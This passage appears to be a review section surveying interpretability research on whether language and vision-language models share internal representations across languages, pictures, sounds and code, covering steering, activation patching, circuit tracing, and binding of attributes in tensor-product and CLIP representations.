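Here h is the hidden state at a middle layer, and x might be a picture, y its caption and u the caption of another picture. The earlier result for translated sentences is one case of this comparison. The picture test used 1,000 captioned images in two vision-language models, and the sound test used 1,000 labelled clips in the audio model SALMONN. In both tests, matching pairs were closer than mismatched ones.

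The arithmetic result is more interesting because it separates meaning from wording. The state for "5+3" was most similar to the one for "five plus three", which could be because the individual words are similar. But "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six", which shares neither of its numbers, than to expressions with a different value. The researchers couldn't run this comparison for code because few pieces of code have an exact English equivalent. They used the logit lens instead, which returned the English word "and" at commas in Python lists.

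They then used English words to steer how the models processed the other types of input:

| Input | What they added or inserted | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Chinese text | The difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" | 1,000 openings per language | The sentiment of the continuation changed about as well as with Spanish or Chinese words |
| Sums such as "4=1+3" | The difference between the hidden states for two number words | 846 | At best, over 90% changed as intended, for example to "4=1+2+1" |
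| Python calls of the form "range(end)" | The difference between the output vectors for "start" and "end" | 159 | At best, 67% became "range(0, end)" |
| Images with two colours | The output vector for a new colour word minus that for the old one | 48 | At best, over 80% of answers named the new colour and the unchanged one |
| Animal sounds | The difference between the output vectors for two animal names | 1,000 | Answers to "Is this animal a mammal?" moved in the intended direction |

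Of these experiments, the one with animal sounds gives the best evidence. The inserted vector concerned a particular animal, but the answer was "yes" or "no", so the later layers had to map the animal to its class. Similarly, the steered Python code contained a 0 rather than the word "start". The colour test is weaker, because the model could repeat the inserted word. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by changing only one of the two colours, since a general push towards "blue" would have affected both.

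In the repaired sums, only the change from "3" to "2" shows an effect of the English number words. The model then added "+1" to make the sum correct, but once "4=1+2" was in the text, a model that can add would complete it the same way without any intervention.

Steering requires less agreement between two codes than replacing a whole state does. In the four-concept example, the step from mouse to horse is (0, 6) in the first space and (−6, 0) in the rotated one. Adding the first space's step to the second space's mouse gives (3, 10), which is still closer to the mouse than to the horse. Steering therefore fails if the codes differ by such a rotation, but it works if they differ by a constant shift, because a shift leaves the steps between positions the same. The steering results show that English and the other inputs share certain directions, though their full states may lie far apart.

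### Tasks that transfer between text and images

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, replaced a whole state across the boundary between text and pictures. They gave a vision-language model five text examples of a task, such as "Greece" followed by "Athens". The hidden state just before the last answer, which they call a task vector, summarises what to do. They copied this single vector into a run that contained only a picture, for instance of another country's landmark or flag, and checked whether the model named the capital. The table gives the average accuracy over six such tasks:

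| | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Image examples in the prompt | not possible | 18% | 43% |
| Task vector from text examples | 32% | 31% | 51% |

A single vector from text worked better than image examples, and better than the full text examples in the prompt, with which the models often just described the picture. The transfer occurred both in models with an adapter and in Mantis-Fuyu, which processes image patches and words in one transformer from the start. The accuracies were modest, though, and on two of the six tasks LLaVA did no better than always giving the most common answer.

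The vector can even come from a model that has never processed a picture. LLaVA and Idefics2 were each built from a text-only language model, and task vectors from those text-only models gave accuracies of 37% and 52% on pictures. Training on images apparently left the older code for tasks in place, so the model seems to handle "name the capital" for pictures with a code it first learned from text.

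A shared code for tasks doesn't imply a shared code for everything the tasks apply to. The vector for "name the capital" specifies an operation, but the model still has to identify the country from the picture. In the same middle layer where task vectors grouped by task, Luo and colleagues found that the states for the images and words themselves did not group by task and depended much more on the type of input.

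In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), image states became more similar to the states of an equivalent text prompt as they passed through the layers. The study then copied image states from late layers back into earlier ones, so that the model processed them again in their more text-like form, and accuracy on visual tasks rose. If the gain comes from the text-like form and not just from the extra processing, the model processes image states better once they resemble text. The common code would then be closer to a text code that pictures enter late than to an amodal one.

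### Words and tasks compared with whole propositions

All of these transfers involved something that a single position or direction could represent, such as a noun, a number, a colour, a sentiment or a task. They are evidence for a common code for such things. But a map-like code could also allow these transfers, just as someone could move a marker from one map to another drawn to the same scale.

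Testing a proposition would take a different swap. One could copy the states for "the dog chased the man" from an English run into a Chinese one, ask in Chinese who did the chasing, and then repeat this with "the man chased the dog". If the answers changed accordingly, the swap would have transferred who did what to whom as well as the words. Wu and colleagues had sentences labelled with roles such as agent and recipient, but they ran no intervention on them. In the colour test they didn't ask which colour was where, because the model couldn't answer such questions reliably even without an intervention.

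Qian and Scherrer came closer, since they used whole sentences and passages. They also included the recent model Qwen3.5 9B. In one group of tests, both runs translated into the same language, so only the content of the copied state could help. At layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, a state from the matching sentence raised the translation score by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, while a state from a different sentence lowered it by 2.4. The state at the last position evidently carries something specific to the sentence, but the effect is small and could come from the first word or the general topic.

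Their reading test gave much larger effects. In Qwen3.5, copying in a matching state at the final layer brought accuracy to 99%, compared with 25% for a state from an unrelated question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 98% and 23%. But the model answered each question by choosing one of four letters. By the final layer, the copied state needs to contain only the chosen letter, so the transfer is weak evidence of how the model represented the passage.

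A state that transfers as a whole may also lack separate parts that researchers can identify. In Gemma, copied states switched 76–97% of outputs to English in some tests. When Qian and Scherrer instead changed only the features they had identified with the two languages, the output almost always stayed in its original language. The set of features may have been incomplete, since it depends on the dictionary used to find them. Even so, the experiment shows that a successful swap doesn't by itself reveal constituents.

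### Whether interventions create artificial states

Another objection applies to all of these experiments. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often push a network into states it never enters by itself. This is harmless if the unusual part of the state lies in directions the later layers ignore. But an intervention can also activate a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that stays inactive on ordinary inputs, and produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

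They illustrate this with a small network that sorts states of four numbers into two classes:

- Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A. That answer comes entirely from one unit in the next layer, which adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two and passes on the result only if it is positive. The unit outputs 0.5 for the steered state but 0 for both natural class A states, so the steering changed the answer through a unit that never contributes to a natural answer of A.

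*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. After each intervention, Liu and Chen forced the units in later layers back into the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then checked how much of the decision disappeared. In the unmodified models, no successful full patch depended heavily on out-of-range activity. At most 0.2% of steering vectors computed as the difference between two averages did.

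Liu and Chen tested the check by planting hidden pathways in the models. It caught 80–94% of the successes that came from planted pathways with out-of-range units, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed in its normal range and only their combination was unusual. They also found that interventions are much less trustworthy when an optimiser searches for a vector that produces the desired answer. On a task with the pronouns "he" and "she", 81–100% of the search's successes went through the planted pathways that the check can detect.

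This objection applies to some experiments on shared codes more than others. When Dumas and colleagues swapped in states from a single source language, they used states that the model had produced, although in another prompt. Their averages over languages are less natural. Wu and colleagues went further in the colour test by inserting a word's output vector and holding it constant through all later layers, which would not happen with an actual picture. In their tests on sums, code and sounds, the effect grew as they made the added vector stronger, so the highest success rates may come from the least natural states.

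None of these researchers trained a vector to produce the answer they wanted, though some chose the layer or strength that worked best. An accidental hidden pathway would also have to produce the right noun in the right language for hundreds of pairs, which is much harder to explain than one flipped decision between two classes. A common code is therefore the more plausible explanation for single words. The case is weaker for pictures and sounds, because Liu and Chen tested only English sentences, and Wu and colleagues inserted English vectors into runs on pictures and sounds but never inserted states from pictures or sounds into runs on text.

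## Evidence from tracing circuits across languages and modalities

Dumas and colleagues found that language models can translate from a concept's representation averaged over several languages, so their later layers can use a concept whichever language it came from. The experiment doesn't show whether the same parts of those layers handle every language, or whether each language has its own parts that only exchange results with the others. Anthropic asks whether Claude has a common core or a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running in parallel.

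Circuit tracing finds the smallest set of components sufficient for a task, called a circuit, so that researchers can compare the circuits for different languages or types of input. The components are usually attention heads and neurons. Each layer has several attention heads, which each collect information from other positions in their own way, and neurons are the individual units of the feed-forward part. Two circuits share structure if they contain the same components, and they share a function if they do the same job. Researchers have to test for both because a network can have either kind of sharing without the other.

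### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The research behind Anthropic's phrase "language of thought" is a set of case studies by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Most neurons take part in several unrelated jobs, so they built a replacement for the feed-forward parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This replacement, a cross-layer transcoder, imitates the output of those parts using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they calculated how much every active feature contributes to later features and to the answer:

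contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one

For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a later feature adds 1 to that later feature. The researchers discarded small contributions, grouped features with related meanings by hand, and tested the resulting diagram by changing those features in Claude itself.

When the "opposite of small" prompt was given in English, French and Chinese, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness in all three languages. Language-specific features, such as one for an opening quotation mark in a French text, then helped to select the right word. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three diagrams. So the three languages mostly activate the same features, but the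 features that most influence the answer overlap less.

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced one part of the computation at a time:

| Part | Where its features were active | Replacement | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last position | Features for synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Early layers, at the word "small" | Features for heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
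| Language | First few layers, last position | Language features from another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first two swaps are good evidence for shared machinery, because features taken from an English prompt had the right effect in French and Chinese. However, the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as in their original prompt before the answer changed, and the reported experiment made them six times as strong. Such strengths are unnatural, so the swap might work partly through a pathway that Claude doesn't normally use. The threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if they share the machinery.

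The separate swaps also suggest a sentence-like division into an operation and its operand. But the two sets of features were active at different positions in the text, one at the word "small" and the other at the end of the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a single hidden state can hold an operation and an operand as separate parts. The diagram also omits a central step. The features for opposites seem to lead to "large" by changing which positions attention heads attend to, but the method holds attention patterns fixed and can't trace this.

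To find out how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations and measured the overlap at each layer:

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

Anthropic measured the overlap between the features activated by a paragraph and by its translation. If each version activates 60 features and 40 are the same, there are 80 distinct features in total, so the overlap is 40/80, or 0.5. Anthropic compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large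 for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share a writing system.

This measure counts a feature if it is active anywhere in the paragraph, so it ignores order and grammatical roles. The result supports a shared vocabulary of features more than a shared grammar.

Claude also reuses features across very different texts in one language. A feature that helps add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active both for the sum 36 + 59 and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A language of thought should make information available in this way to any task that needs it.

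English still has a special position in Claude. The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages, and those equivalents depend more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are multilingual and that English is the default output. This agrees with Qian and Scherrer's finding that the signal to write English arrives before the content.

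Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published case studies as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample. Their transcoder may also split one mechanism into two features, perhaps one for each language, so they regard the sharing they found as a lower bound. Goodfire, an interpretability company, replicated the approach on a simple mechanism and broadly confirmed it, but found hints that different tools of this kind may divide the same mechanism differently. A figure such as 20 out of 27 therefore depends on the set of features used to analyze Claude.

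### Models trained with and without English

Researchers can't tell from a single finished model whether the shared features depend on the dominance of English in training. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four of the models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 90% of the training text for one and as little as 20% for another, with the rest divided equally among the other languages. Another model was trained without English.

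They gave each transcoder feature a multilingual score:

score = −Σ p log p / log 5

Here p is the share of the text samples activating the feature that are in a given language, and the sum runs over the five languages. A feature that responds to one language scores 0, one that responds equally to two scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model without English had the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so a shared middle region doesn't require English. Harrasse and colleagues go too far in calling this region a property of the architecture, because their four-layer models didn't have the pattern.

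A high score doesn't establish shared meaning either, because a feature that responds to the end of a sentence in every language would score 1. Lindsey and colleagues' test guards against this by including a comparison with unrelated paragraphs. Harrasse and colleagues also traced circuits for individual prompts, such as a list of the seasons with the last word missing. The middle layers of these circuits usually contained multilingual groups of features, but circuits for determiners (words such as "the" and "a") were mostly specific to one language. Determiners vary much more between languages than the names of the seasons do, so it makes sense that their circuits share less.

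The output language depended largely on a few features in the late layers, each active on 50–100% of the tokens in its language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off one language's features and added another's, the right word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking. Bringing that word to the top usually took further changes, so these features do not fully control the output language. English had fewer such features than the other languages, which fits its role as the default output.

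Harrasse and colleagues also examined why their models performed worse in other languages despite the shared middle layers. They trained the model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and checked which features changed. Most of the change was in the late layers, where the model converts its results into a particular language. Arabic had an additional problem at the input, because the tokenizer often split words into small fragments that the layers up to layer 3 had to reassemble.

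A model can thus fail in one language even if its shared circuits are intact. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues discuss a similar case, where a model can answer a question that combines several facts when asked in English but not when asked in another language. The model might lack the facts in that language, or it might have them but be unable to retrieve them. Harrasse and colleagues' results make the second explanation more plausible, though their models were small.

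### Grammatical circuits in different languages

The languages of the world express many of the same meanings with different grammar, so grammar is a good test of when a model reuses its components. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, first chose a task that works the same way in English and Chinese. Given "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research on GPT-2 had found a circuit for this task in which different attention heads carry out the steps:

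1. Some heads detect that "Susan" occurs twice.
2. Others stop later heads from attending to "Susan".
3. The last group copies the remaining name, "Mary", into the answer.

In the multilingual model BLOOM-560M, mostly the same attention heads served the same functions in English and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues recorded how often each head made a large contribution to the English and Chinese versions of a task. The correlation between the two versions was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task.

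They also compared English GPT-2 small with a Chinese model of the same design, neither trained on the other's language. Both had learned largely the same procedure, with a few differences in how they suppressed the wrong name. Similar circuits in separate models don't imply a common code, just as matching similarity structures don't. BLOOM provides better evidence for a common code because the same heads, with the same weights, process both languages.

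Zhang and colleagues' second task involved the past tense, which English marks on the verb ("walk", "walked") but Chinese doesn't. Qwen2-0.5B had to repeat a verb from one sentence in another sentence about a different time. Some attention heads copied the verb in both languages. When the researchers switched these off, the correct verb fell by an average of 142 places in the model's ranking of predictions in English and 202 in Chinese. Other heads, which favoured past-tense forms over present-tense ones, were important only in English.

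Late feed-forward layers also mattered only in English. Without them, the share of English cases in which the model preferred the past tense to the present fell from 97% to 47%, while the share of Chinese cases in which it ranked the right verb first fell only from 25% to 24%. The Chinese share was low to begin with, which weakens the comparison. But the result fits a model that finds the verb with shared components and adds the English ending with specialized ones.

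Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended this research to 29 languages and five model families in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. They studied subject–verb agreement, as in Spanish "yo hablo" (I speak) and "ella habla" (she speaks). They copied one attention head's output at a time from a run with one pronoun into a run with another, and measured how much of the preference for the first pronoun's verb form each copy restored. Suppose the model favours "habla" by 4 points after "ella" and "hablo" by 4 points after "yo", a difference of 8 points. If copying one head's output from the "ella" run into the "yo" run reduces the preference for "hablo" to 2 points, that head has restored 2 of the 8 points, or 25%.

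The important heads were in similar places across the 24 languages that mark agreement, even those not closely related. Languages without agreement matched this pattern much less. English was in between, but moved closer to the languages with agreement when the subject was "he" or "she", the only case in the test where an English verb changes. The model therefore seems to share these heads across languages when the grammatical operation is the same.

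Gidi and colleagues also found that shared heads distribute attention similarly across languages, with an average similarity of about 0.93. But most heads would look alike on this measure, because it divided attention only among the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else, and about 70% went to everything else. Their prompts were conjugation exercises instead of ordinary sentences, and they didn't trace the feed-forward layers, where Zhang and colleagues found the main difference between English and Chinese.

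The same components can process different codes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that most of the active heads and feed-forward parts in two multilingual models were the same for all languages. The paper suggests that language-specific signals pass through these shared components, much as telephone calls in English and Chinese use the same cables. In one of the models, Gemma-2 2B, circuits also differed more between less closely related languages. The swaps by Lindsey and colleagues are therefore better evidence for a common code than a count of shared components, because they transfer particular content.

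### Separate circuits for pictures and text

Pictures and text share far fewer model components than different languages do. *Same Task, Different Circuits* compared the two formats on five tasks in three vision-language models (Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B). The tasks were counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling facts about people or landmarks, and judging the mood of a scene. Each task had a text version and a picture version. For counting, the model received either a list such as "book tree book cup" or a picture of the objects, followed by a question about how many there were of one kind.

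The researchers estimated how much each attention head and neuron contributed to the right answer. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer when they replaced all other components' activity with activity from a prompt with a different answer. The text circuits contained 7% of the model's components on average, and the picture circuits 15%. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of components two circuits shared by the number in at least one of them. They corrected for chance much as Gröger and colleagues did, using same-sized random circuits as the baseline.

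On average only 18% of the components were shared. They also divided each circuit by position, into the part that processes the data (the list or the picture), the part that processes the question and the part that produces the answer. They then exchanged one part at a time between the two circuits:

| Part of the circuit | Components shared | Effect of using the other circuit's part |
|---|---|---|
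| Data | Near zero | As bad as using random components |
| Question | 12% | Little loss |
| Answer | 38% | Little loss |

The near-zero overlap for the data is unsurprising, since a list of words and a set of image patches need different processing. It is more surprising that the important components for the question are mostly different, since its words are the same in both versions. These components can still replace one another, so the two circuits have the same function but little shared structure.

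The exchange supports a common code more strongly than the low overlap suggests. When the question components from the picture circuit worked on a text prompt, they had to use information that came from text, without any researcher converting it first. The low overlap may also depend partly on the method. If several sets of components in a model can do the same job, small differences in importance can decide which set passes the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit.

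### Late agreement between pictures and text

The same models usually did better with text than with pictures. Qwen2-VL, for example, solved 99% of the arithmetic problems as text and 68% as pictures. There were exceptions, such as Pixtral, which counted objects correctly in 66% of pictures but only 49% of lists. The researchers attribute the usual gap to timing. In most cases, the model's internal states for pictures closely resembled those for text only after it had moved the information from the picture to later positions, too late to help it answer the question.

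Their test was back-patching, which copies picture states from later layers into earlier ones. It raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the accuracy gap between pictures and text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on factual recall to 17.8 for Pixtral on mood. On a standard set of questions about images, all three models improved by 3 to 5 points.

To check whether the extra processing alone explained the improvement, the researchers applied the same procedure to the text versions, and the gains were smaller in roughly 79% of cases. This control is weak for tasks where text accuracy was already close to 100%, since it could barely improve. The researchers also tried many pairs of layers and reported the best one for each task, which may overstate the benefit. Still, repeating the procedure reduced accuracy in almost every case, so more processing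 alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

The late agreement may still be compatible with Krojer and colleagues' finding that adapters place image states among text's middle-layer states from the start, because the two studies made different comparisons. Krojer and colleagues compared image states with text states from any layer, whereas this study compared them at the same layer. If an image's states resemble layer-10 text when they enter the model, they will differ from text at layer 1, even if the model eventually represents both in the same way.

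In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used transcoders on Gemma 3 4B and also found that features combining visual and semantic content appeared late, from about layer 20 of 34. Before that, visual and semantic features formed largely separate streams. Features for visual likeness persisted even in high layers, where some responded to sea otters, seals and beavers alike, though these belong to different categories.

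When the model received a picture of the sum "1+2", visual features for the numeral 3 became active in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model did part of the sum with visual features. If so, the model doesn't simply extract the numbers from a picture and pass them to the addition features it uses for text. But the researchers admit that it's hard to tell whether such features carry out the calculation or only represent its result.

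In another experiment, they suppressed the features for Mars in a picture of Mars and activated features from a picture of Earth. Later features and the model's answer changed to Earth. This confirms that the visual features affect the answer. But both sets of features came from pictures, so the experiment doesn't test whether images and text share a code. They also studied only one model and relied on people to interpret its circuits.

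### One code or two processes with a translation step

The circuit evidence suggests that models process different languages with one shared system in their middle layers, and use language-specific components in their early and late layers and for grammar that only some languages have. The evidence on pictures and text is harder to interpret because their circuits do equivalent jobs with mostly different parts. The model might represent both in one code but process it with two sets of components, as two calculators can store numbers in the same binary notation but add them with different hardware. Or it might process pictures and text separately and translate the results of one into the code of the other.

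The question and answer components worked with either type of input when they were exchanged, which favours the first reading for the later part of the task. The data components and the back-patching results favour the second reading, with picture data entering the text code late.

The two readings make different predictions about partial results. Suppose a model has represented that there are three cups but has not yet prepared its answer. Researchers could copy the state that represents "three" from a picture run into a text run that asks whether there are more cups than books, then do the reverse. The model should continue correctly in both directions if it uses one code, but if it uses two, the transfer should fail unless the researchers first apply a fitted conversion, such as a rotation. *Same Task, Different Circuits* exchanged components between circuits, not partial results between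 runs.

Researchers could also look for the translation step. If pictures have their own process, switching off the translation components should stop the model from describing a picture in words but leave purely visual abilities intact, such as judging internally that two pictures show the same number of objects. If all reasoning about pictures depends on the text code, both abilities should fail. A third test would train only the question components from the picture circuit on a new type of question. Performance on text should improve too if pictures and text share a process, but there is no reason to expect this if their processes are separate.

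The answer may lie between the two readings, because separate processes could exchange their results in a common code. Some theories of consciousness call this a global workspace, a limited store whose contents are available to many specialised processes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude has something similar. A commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), notes that the architecture starts without separate modules and that the division between a workspace and other processing emerged in training. In a vision-language model with such a workspace, circuits for pictures and text could have few components in common and still share a code for results such as "three" or "France", while the processes that produce those results could each use a different format.

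## Evidence on parts, roles and binding in shared spaces

Even if pictures and text share a code for results such as "three" or "France", a thought needs more than a collection of such items. A scene with a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere. To answer questions about either scene, a network has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape, which researchers call the binding problem. Adding vectors doesn't solve it. Suppose a network uses these four:

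- red: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- blue: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- cube: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- sphere: (0, 0, 0, 1)

If the network represents a scene as the sum of its features, both scenes become (1, 1, 1, 1), and no later component can distinguish them. Other vectors would give the same problem, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor product. The network has a vector for each role, such as "colour of the cube", and multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role before it adds anything. Take (2, 1) for red, (1, 3) for blue, (1, 1) for the role of the cube's colour and (1, −1) for the role of the sphere's colour. Each product is then a small grid with two rows:

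| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Red as the cube's colour | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Blue as the sphere's colour | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| **Sum: red cube, blue sphere** | **3, 1** | **4, −2** |
| Blue as the cube's colour | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Red as the sphere's colour | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| **Sum: blue cube, red sphere** | **3, −1** | **4, 2** |

The two scenes now have different grids. A later component recovers the cube's colour from the first grid by multiplying each row by the cube's role vector and adding up the results. The top row gives 3 + 1 = 4 and the bottom row gives 4 − 2 = 2. Dividing (4, 2) by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (2, 1), which is red. The same steps with the sphere's role vector give (2, 6) and then (1, 3), which is blue.

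This simple recovery is exact only because the role vectors are at right angles. Otherwise the answer about the cube would include some of the sphere's colour. Role vectors with two entries allow only two roles at right angles. The method also needs a lot of space, since binding fillers of 1,000 entries to roles of 20 entries takes 20,000 numbers, and putting one structure inside another multiplies the size again.

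### Recoverable parts and literal parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that the constituents of a complex representation must occur in it, but neither (2, 1) nor (1, 3) occurs in the grid for the first scene. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that tensor products can simulate compositionality, but object that the original elements don't keep their identity, so the representation loses role-filler independence. In the example, red contributes the numbers 2, 2, 1, 1 as the cube's colour but 2, −2, 1, −1 as the sphere's.

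Defenders of tensor products can reply that the network only needs to be able to recover the fillers and to use them. A component that applies the right role vector gets (2, 1) for red, regardless of which shape is red or what colour the other shape is. The same role vector recovers any other filler, including one that has never had that role. A tensor product representation therefore has role-filler independence, if that independence concerns what later operations can extract from a representation.

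The reply is stronger than it may seem, because whether red appears as a separate part depends on the choice of axes. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the role vectors, the first scene's grid has 2, 1 in the top row and 1, 3 in the bottom row. Red fills the left column and blue the right, so each is literally a separate part, as Fodor requires. Apart from a constant factor, the two grids differ only by a change of axes, and a network's weights can compensate for that change without altering its behaviour. It would be odd if one grid were sentence-like and the other not. The objection still applies where the role vectors are not at right angles and the fillers interfere with one another, but that interference is a matter of degree.

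Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that such a network merely implements a symbolic system, but that would concede that it has a language of thought at a higher level. For real networks, it matters whether their own later layers recover this information. Millière and Buckner hold that information in a network counts as a representation only if the network uses it, so altering the information should change the network's behaviour in a way that makes sense.

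### Bindings that CLIP keeps but does not match

CLIP turns a whole picture or caption into one vector, which has to capture which properties belong to which objects. This is the binding problem. Earlier research had found that CLIP often treats a caption as an unordered "bag of words". For example, it may match a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle with "a blue square and an orange triangle". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, asked whether the bindings are lost in the encoders or in the comparison between their vectors.

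They confirmed the failure on three sets of artificial two-object scenes. They then trained linear probes to read the attribute of a named object, such as the colour of the cube, from the picture's vector alone or the caption's vector alone. The test scenes used combinations of objects and attributes that were absent from the training data.

| Scenes | Choosing the right caption over one with swapped attributes | Probe on the picture's vector | Probe on the caption's vector |
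|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, with attributes independent of position) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Guessing would score 0.50 in the caption test. For the probes, Koishigarina and colleagues give chance levels of 0.12 or 0.25, but these are too low as a standard for binding, because a probe could guess right about half the time from a vector that records only which two colours are present. Their control, for which they trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, is a better standard. Probes on these encoders scored 0.66 for pictures and 0.85 for captions. CLIP's scores are clearly higher, so its vectors do contain bindings, though the margin for captions is much narrower than the comparison with 0.12 suggests.

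CLIP's training can explain why the comparison is insensitive to which attribute belongs to which object, since the other captions in a batch rarely describe the same objects with their attributes swapped. Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a single linear transformation of the caption vectors, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. The transformation improved matching on several collections of real photographs, with the encoders unchanged. The two encoders therefore seem to have separate codes for binding that a researcher can align, although their codes for which objects and colours are present match well enough.

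### Whether a single vector is enough

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better training can't solve the problem. In their view, no space that gives each picture and caption a single vector of fixed length, compared by cosine, can identify the objects in a picture and also keep track of their attributes:

1. A picture of a car and a ball should be close to the vectors for a car and for a ball, and far from those for all other objects. The best vector v for it maximises v · car + v · ball, minus the products of v with every other object.
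2. This is the same as maximising v · (2 car + 2 ball − the sum of all objects). If the objects' vectors point evenly in all directions, their sum is close to zero, so the best v points along car + ball.
3. A red car should stay closer to other cars than to other objects, but be closer to "red" than a black car is. Its vector is therefore the car's, slightly shortened, plus a small multiple p of "red".
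4. If red suits cars and balls equally well, p is the same for both. The same holds for the multiple q of "black".
5. Up to its length, the vector for a red car and a black ball is then

(1 − δ)(car + ball) + p · red + q · black

where δ is the amount of shortening. A black car and a red ball get exactly the same vector, so the binding is lost.

The first step is weak because Kang and colleagues require the best vector for a picture. The picture only needs to be closer to the names of its objects than to other names, and many vectors satisfy this. We can add a fifth number to the scenes in the opening example, 0.5 if the cube is the red one and −0.5 if the sphere is, and do the same for the captions. The picture (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5) then has a cosine of 1 with its own caption and 0.88 with the swapped one. Its cosine with "cube" alone is still 0.49, compared with 0 for a shape that isn't in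 the picture. So one vector per input, compared by cosine, can hold this binding. Tensor products extend this method to many colours and shapes but need many more entries.

Kang and colleagues also argue that such a space can't represent negation, and mention that search engines using CLIP return yellow coats for "not a yellow coat". On their account, the ideal place for "not a cat" is directly opposite "cat". But if both phrases were negated this way, "not a cat" and "not a dog" would be only as similar as "cat" and "dog", since (−a) · (−b) = a · b. They should be more similar, because most things are neither. Here too, though, the vectors need not be in the ideal place. If the vector for every negated phrase also had a component in one shared direction, at right angles to the rest, "not a cat" and "not a dog" would be closer together, and that direction would act rather like a symbol for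 "not".

The argument explains why a system that puts every picture at the best point for naming its objects will lose bindings, but it therefore doesn't show that a single vector can't bind. Koishigarina and colleagues' results support this narrower reading, since CLIP's actual vectors differ between swapped scenes, and a linear transformation makes the difference useful.

Kang and colleagues' own remedy keeps more vectors. CLIP computes a vector for every word and every image patch but normally discards all but one on each side. They calculated the cosine of every word with every patch and trained a small network to score the resulting table. These are their accuracies in per cent, alongside a model of CLIP's type that other researchers had fine-tuned on deliberately confusing captions:

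| Test | CLIP | Fine-tuned model | Word-by-patch table | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of simple shapes (CLEVR) | 20.2 | 21.8 | 39.9 | 25 |
| Colours of natural objects | 63.1 | 79.2 | 95.7 | 50 |
| Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | 30.5 | 33.2 | 63.7 | 25 |
| Negation (NegBench, COCO pictures) | 41.5 | 31.4 | 48.6 | 25 |

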